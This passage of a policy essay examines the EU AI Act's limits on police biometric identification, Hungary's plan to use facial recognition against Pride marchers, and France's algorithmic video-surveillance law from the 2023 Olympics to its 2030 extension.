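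Even if the exclusion is valid, it covers only systems used *exclusively* for the excluded purposes, so it does not give police a general exemption. If an intelligence service and the ordinary police share a facial recognition system, the Act applies to it. The Court has also defined national security narrowly, as protection against threats, such as terrorism, that could seriously destabilise a country. It distinguishes these threats from public disturbances and from serious crime in general, so a road blockade by climate protesters would not normally qualify.

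Other laws still apply. The Dutch digital-rights lawyer Anton Ekker told Maggiore and colleagues that it is "not correct" to say that exceptions make things allowed, because national constitutions and other laws still protect fundamental rights. He expected the exemptions to have little practical effect. Vogiatzoglou adds that EU data-protection law still covers security work that uses data from companies or the police, and that the European Convention on Human Rights has no national-security exclusion.

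Ekker is right about the law, but the exclusion removes safeguards that these other laws may not replace. Under the AI Act, police must obtain permission and register a system before they use it, or soon afterwards in an emergency. Someone who relies on a constitution usually has to discover the surveillance and then go to court. Rosamunde van Brakel, who teaches the legal and ethical issues of AI in Brussels, told the same journalists that oversight mostly begins after the violation, and that the people affected often can't bring a complaint or don't trust anyone to take it seriously. The EU states also have no common definition of national security beyond the Court's, so a government can apply the label before it has to defend it.

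### The rules since February 2025

The ban on live identification has applied since 2 February 2025, but the rules for enforcing it took effect only on 2 August 2026. In between, police who broke the ban were acting illegally, but many countries had no working authority to stop them. The European Commission's *Report adopted pursuant to Article 112(1) of Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (May 2026) found that countries were still choosing their authorities and had little practical experience with the bans. Most governments the Commission consulted saw no need to change the list of prohibited practices.

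The first serious test came in Hungary, where parliament, under Viktor Orbán, became the first in the EU to outlaw LGBTI-themed assemblies in March 2025. The law allowed fines for organisers and participants and let police use facial recognition, according to ILGA-Europe's *Annual Review 2026 Hungary* (2026). Benifei told Euronews (2025) that the plan was illegal because the AI Act forbids using biometric cameras on peaceful protesters unless they are linked to serious crimes such as homicide or terrorism.

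Benifei was right about live cameras, because joining a banned march is not among the 16 kinds of offence and a fine is far below the four-year threshold. But Biometric Update's *Hungary called out for plan to use facial recognition for LGBTQ surveillance* reported that, according to a Commission spokesperson, the answer would depend on whether police worked in real time or from recordings. The Act's rules on recordings did not yet apply. Hungarian police could therefore film a march, identify the participants that evening and avoid the ban on live use, although data-protection law and the EU Charter still bound them. EDRi had warned about this gap when it refused to treat live and retrospective identification differently.

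ECNL's *Civil society urges the European Commission to uphold the AI Act* (2025) records that ECNL and two other rights groups asked the Commission to open infringement proceedings against Hungary in September 2025, before a Pride march in the city of Pécs. Before any proceedings began, Péter Magyar's party defeated Orbán in April 2026. On 13 October, parliament voted by 139 to 51 to remove the anti-LGBT provisions from the 2021 child-protection law, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Hungary cuts anti-LGBT legislation* (2026). The assembly ban had relied on that law's list of forbidden content. Bayer's *Kurswechsel in Ungarn* (2026) reported that human rights advocates welcomed the vote but still saw decisive gaps. The police's wider powers came from amendments to a separate act on facial recognition, and it is unclear whether those amendments remain in force.

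The gap for recordings should have narrowed in August 2026, when the duties for high-risk systems were due to take effect. The EU postponed them a week beforehand through the Digital Omnibus on AI, a law amending the AI Act. It came into force on 27 July and moved the start for systems in areas such as law enforcement to 2 December 2027, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* lists biometrics among the fields affected.

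The authorisation rule for searching recordings is one of those duties, so police will not need authorisation under the Act for such searches until 16 months later than planned. The delay makes it hard to sustain EDRi's 2024 argument that retrospective identification was "de-facto banned" until countries changed their laws to meet the Act's conditions, because those conditions do not yet apply. Until December 2027, the main limits are national law and EU data-protection law, which already allows police to process biometric data only when strictly necessary and with safeguards. The delay does not affect the ban on live identification.

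## France's Olympic camera law: the arguments and the results

On 19 May 2023, seven months before the AI Act deal, France legalised a form of live surveillance that the Act's ban does not cover. Its law on the Paris Olympic and Paralympic Games allowed algorithmic video surveillance as an experiment until 31 March 2025. The camera clause was Article 7 of the bill and became Article 10 of the final law, as OLN (2023), a coalition of French civil-liberties groups, noted in its submission against it.

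### What the law allowed

Article 10 covered sporting, recreational and cultural events whose size or circumstances exposed them to a particular risk of terrorism or serious harm to people. A risk to property alone was not enough. The software could analyse live images from drones and existing surveillance cameras in and around the venue, in public transport and on the roads leading there. Despite its title, the law was not confined to the Olympics, and the government mentioned open-air concerts and Christmas markets as possible uses.

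Parliament left the list of incidents to a government decree. The government planned to include:

- abandoned objects;
- weapons that someone is openly carrying or using;
- people or vehicles going the wrong way;
- people or vehicles in a closed or sensitive zone;
- people lying on the ground;
- sudden crowd movements;
- dangerous concentrations of people;
- fire or smoke.

When the software detected one of these, it alerted an operator in a control room, who looked at the images and decided whether to send anyone. An alert could not by itself justify a prosecution or any other decision about an individual. The law prohibited facial recognition, biometric identification, the use of biometric data and automatic links with other databases of personal data. The prefect, the state's local representative, had to authorise each deployment, for renewable periods of up to a month.

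### The open letter and the government's answer

On 7 March 2023, EDRi and 37 other organisations asked the National Assembly to consider rejecting the clause. They warned in Human Rights Watch's *Civil society public letter on the proposed French law* that France would become the first EU state to explicitly legalise this kind of surveillance. They argued that the government had not shown the software to be necessary, and that untargeted analysis of public spaces could deter people from assembling. In 2021, Naranjo had expressed the same fear about strikes and protests. The signatories also expected the software to treat begging or standing about in a group as "atypical", which would harm homeless and poor people.

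The government's list of incidents did not include begging or loitering, so this last fear was partly misplaced. But someone sleeping rough could still trigger the alert for a person on the ground.

Left-wing and green deputies referred the law to the Conseil constitutionnel, France's constitutional court. In its written defence, the French government (2023) argued that the law added no cameras and let nobody watch images they could not already watch, so any intrusion into privacy came from the older laws that had authorised the cameras. It said the law did not affect the right to protest, because a sporting, recreational or cultural event by definition excludes a workers' march or a political, trade-union or religious gathering. It added that Madrid's Atocha station and the city of Amsterdam already used similar software. The experiment was meant to find out whether the software would help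 the French police.

The government partly acknowledged a weakness in the argument about existing images. Officers may be entitled to watch every camera, but they can't do so in practice. The national railway, SNCF, has about 70,000 cameras and only a few dozen operators to watch them. Software can examine all the images, most of which nobody would otherwise look at as they come in.

In *Décision n° 2023-850 DC* of 17 May 2023, the Conseil constitutionnel held that systematic automated analysis considerably increases the amount and precision of the information that can be extracted from images, so the law needed specific safeguards. The judges found the safeguards sufficient, with one reservation. Under the law, a prefect "may" end an authorisation once the conditions for it no longer hold, and the judges ruled that the prefect must do so immediately. The government already read the clause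 this way, as it had told the judges a week earlier.

In another passage, which mattered more later, the judges wrote that before making the system permanent, Parliament would have to draw conclusions from an evaluation and weigh the system's effectiveness in preventing public disorder against its intrusion into privacy. The court could then review the system's constitutionality again.

### Is it biometric if nobody is named?

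The signatories argued that the law's ban on biometric data was fictitious, because the software could not work without such data. They relied on the GDPR, the EU's data-protection regulation, which defines biometric data as data that come from technical processing of someone's physical, physiological or behavioural characteristics and that allow or confirm that person's unique identification.

The signatories argued that the software has to analyse posture, gait and gestures to detect suspicious events, which requires isolating each person from the background. Citing the EU's data-protection authorities, they held that singling someone out of a crowd is already "unique identification", whether or not anyone knows the person's name. The government replied that the software reports events and situations, not individuals.

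The answer depends partly on the incident. Software can detect smoke or an abandoned bag without analysing anybody's body, and measuring crowd density requires little more than counting people. But to detect a fall, the software has to recognise the position of a human body, and to detect someone going the wrong way, it has to follow that person for at least a few moments. The first part of the definition could well apply in these last two cases.

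The second part of the definition is harder to satisfy. Software that detects a man falling has to register that a person is there, but it doesn't have to distinguish him from other men or recognise him at the next camera. If separating a figure from the background counted as identification, almost any program that tracks pedestrians would meet the second part, which would then exclude very little. The signatories' reading would be much stronger for a system that followed someone between cameras by gait or build, because it would have to recognise the same person again.

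The Conseil constitutionnel repeated the statutory ban without examining how the software worked. It left the government to make sure, when it wrote the decree, that the chosen incidents could be detected without biometric data.

The signatories also argued that systems which analyse people's behaviour can be as invasive as those that identify them, an argument that does not depend on the definition. An alert may bring a police officer, who can ask for a name, so the legal classification of the data makes little difference to the person stopped. The danger is still narrower than with facial recognition, because the police cannot use a program that only counts a crowd to find out afterwards who was in it.

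However, French law has separate rules that allow the police to analyse the same footage later with other software in criminal investigations. In December 2024 the regulator CNIL ordered the interior ministry and six municipalities to correct failings in their use of one such program, BriefCam, which has a facial recognition function. CNIL found that police did not generally use that function, but it had learned of one investigation in which they did. That investigation was unrelated to the Olympic experiment, but it means that the ban on facial recognition applied to the experiment's software, not to everything the police might do with the images.

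Even if the critics had won the argument about biometric data, the AI Act would not have banned France's system. The Act's ban on real-time use covers only identification, so it would not have applied to software that detects falls. The signatories had also argued that classifying behaviour as "risky" would be biometric categorisation, which some members of the European Parliament wanted to prohibit entirely. The final Act prohibits it only for sensitive traits, which do not include behaviour such as walking the wrong way through a station. France could therefore keep its system without using any of the police exceptions it had fought for in Brussels, although the GDPR still applied.

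### What the evaluation found

The law required an evaluation before the experiment ended, and the Comité d'évaluation, chaired by Christian Vigouroux, carried it out. Its report, *Expérimentation de traitements algorithmiques d'images légalement collectées* (2025), covers the four organisations that used the software: the Paris police, SNCF, the Paris transport operator RATP, and Cannes, the only municipality to take part.

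The committee had two groups of members. One consisted of members of parliament, a mayor and specialists in data protection, technology and civil liberties. The other represented the services involved, including the police, SNCF and RATP, so some of the users helped evaluate their own experiment. Users also supplied the figures from each test. The committee visited control rooms, for example during a Depeche Mode concert in Paris in March 2024 and the Cannes film festival that May. It also heard from the software companies, CNIL and two critics of the law, the Ligue des droits de l'Homme and EDRi's French member La Quadrature du Net.

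Despite the number of visits, the committee's evidence was limited. The Paris police, SNCF and RATP all used software from one company, Wintics, while only Cannes tested its competitor Videtics. The committee had about nine months, and it settled its evaluation protocol on 25 July 2024, the day before the Games opened. The Paris police did not tell it in time about some of the Olympic sites, including the Palace of Versailles. The committee also had trouble measuring missed incidents, because an operator can check whether an alert was false, but finding what the software missed requires knowing everything that happened in front of the cameras.

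The software's performance varied widely by type of incident. The committee found it broadly satisfactory for intrusions into closed zones, movement in the wrong direction and crowd density. Results were still uncertain for sudden crowd movements and uneven for abandoned objects and firearms. The software was very poor at detecting fires and people who had fallen, incidents in which a quick alert could save a life.

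The committee described the software's operational value as limited but real. It was greatest for detecting intrusions and movement in the wrong direction. The software measured crowd density fairly well, but officers had so far gained little from those alerts. Only a small number of interventions resulted from the software.

The system was also less useful during the Olympics than at ordinary events, although the Games had been the reason for introducing it. The authorities had filled the sites with police, soldiers, transport staff, private guards and volunteers, so they had less need of software to detect trouble. Operators also had only about four months to calibrate the software, and the law did not let them run it outside qualifying events to adjust it. These circumstances make the Games a poor test of what the software could do with more time. Teams at the Stade de France and in Cannes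 used it repeatedly and were able to adapt it.

The committee concluded that the experimental system, as it stood, did not infringe public freedoms in either its design or its use. It considered the public insufficiently informed and noted that very few people had sent in any reaction. Because the system had tight limits on where, when and why the police could use it, the committee's conclusion doesn't automatically apply to a system with looser limits.

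The committee left politicians to decide whether to abandon the system, extend it or make it permanent. In February 2025 the Senate concluded that the results didn't justify either making it permanent or abandoning it.

### From 2025 to 2030

Parliament first tried to extend the experiment in spring 2025, through an amendment to a transport security law. On 24 April the Conseil constitutionnel struck down the amendment because it had no link, even an indirect one, with the original bill. The defect was procedural, so the judges did not decide whether an extension was justified. La Quadrature du Net (2025) cited the ruling soon afterwards when challenging another law. The experiment had expired on 31 March, before the ruling, and France had no legal basis for it for more than ten months.

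The government tried again in the bill for the 2030 Winter Olympics, which France is to host. Parliament adopted that bill on 5 February 2026, reopening the experiment on the same terms until 31 December 2027. Six weeks later, the Conseil d'État, which advises the government on its bills, gave its opinion on a further extension. Its *Avis sur un projet de loi renforçant la sécurité du quotidien* (2026) concerns an everyday security bill that became known as RIPOST.

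The Conseil constitutionnel upheld most of RIPOST on 14 August 2026 and struck down several provisions, according to RTL's *Une "intransigeance avec la délinquance* (2026). The camera clause survived as Article 50, La Quadrature du Net's *Loi RIPOST adoptée* (2026) reported. The changes are considerable:

| | 2023 Olympic law | 2030 Games law | RIPOST |
|---|---|---|---|
| End date | 31 March 2025 | 31 December 2027 | 31 December 2030 |
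| Where police may use the software | Sporting, recreational and cultural events at particular risk, and nearby transport | The same | Also other events at particular risk, and public buildings and places on a ministerial list |
| Longest authorisation | One month, renewable | The same | One month for events; three months for places at exceptional risk, both renewable; for places at permanent risk, as long as the cameras themselves are authorised |

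La Quadrature du Net warned that the renewable three-month authorisations could make the surveillance almost permanent. The text that the Sénat adopted in July sets no three-month limit for places at permanent risk. The interior minister decides which places qualify, and the list was still unpublished in September. CNIL had asked the minister to justify individually each place where the risk was not permanent.

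The other important change is that the software can be used at protests. In 2023 the government defended the law before the constitutional judges by pointing out that it did not cover political and trade-union gatherings. RIPOST extends the software to "events" of any kind that are at particular risk. The Conseil d'État acknowledged that these include events where people exercise their freedom to demonstrate or worship. An amendment in the Assemblée nationale would have excluded political and trade-union protests, but the adopted text has no such exclusion. The police may still use the software only where there is a risk of terrorism or serious harm to people, and only to look for incidents on the official list.

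The arguments for extending the trial were based on the evaluation and the 2030 Games. Since the software had worked for some incidents and failed for others, a longer trial could show whether it improved with calibration. The committee had also found that the software's usefulness depended on running it for long enough. In 2025 the Conseil d'État accepted that a simple renewal was an adequate response and would let Parliament decide later whether to keep or abandon the technique. In 2026 it added that running the trial until 2030 would allow a better evaluation, especially as the wider scope introduced new conditions.

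This reasoning supports the renewal to 2027 better than it supports RIPOST. The first renewal repeated the experiment under the same rules and required a new report by September 2027. RIPOST changed the rules before that report could be written and moved the report's deadline to 2030. The Winter Games also don't justify letting the police use the software all year round at buildings unrelated to sport.

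In their 2023 letter, the 38 organisations said they were concerned that France would not abandon algorithmic surveillance after 2025. France has since kept the system and expanded it. La Quadrature du Net calls this a strategy of "small steps". The Conseil d'État similarly observed, about the RIPOST bill as a whole, that governments often justify a measure by exceptional circumstances and later extend it or make it permanent in stages. It nevertheless found no legal obstacle to the camera clause.

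The system is still temporary in law, however. It lapsed once, Parliament has had to vote for every extension, and it will end in December 2030 unless Parliament votes again. Lawmakers also dropped an amendment that would have legalised similar software in shops. The experiment now covers more places and a longer period, but both extensions kept the ban on facial recognition, so it has not so far become a system for identifying people.
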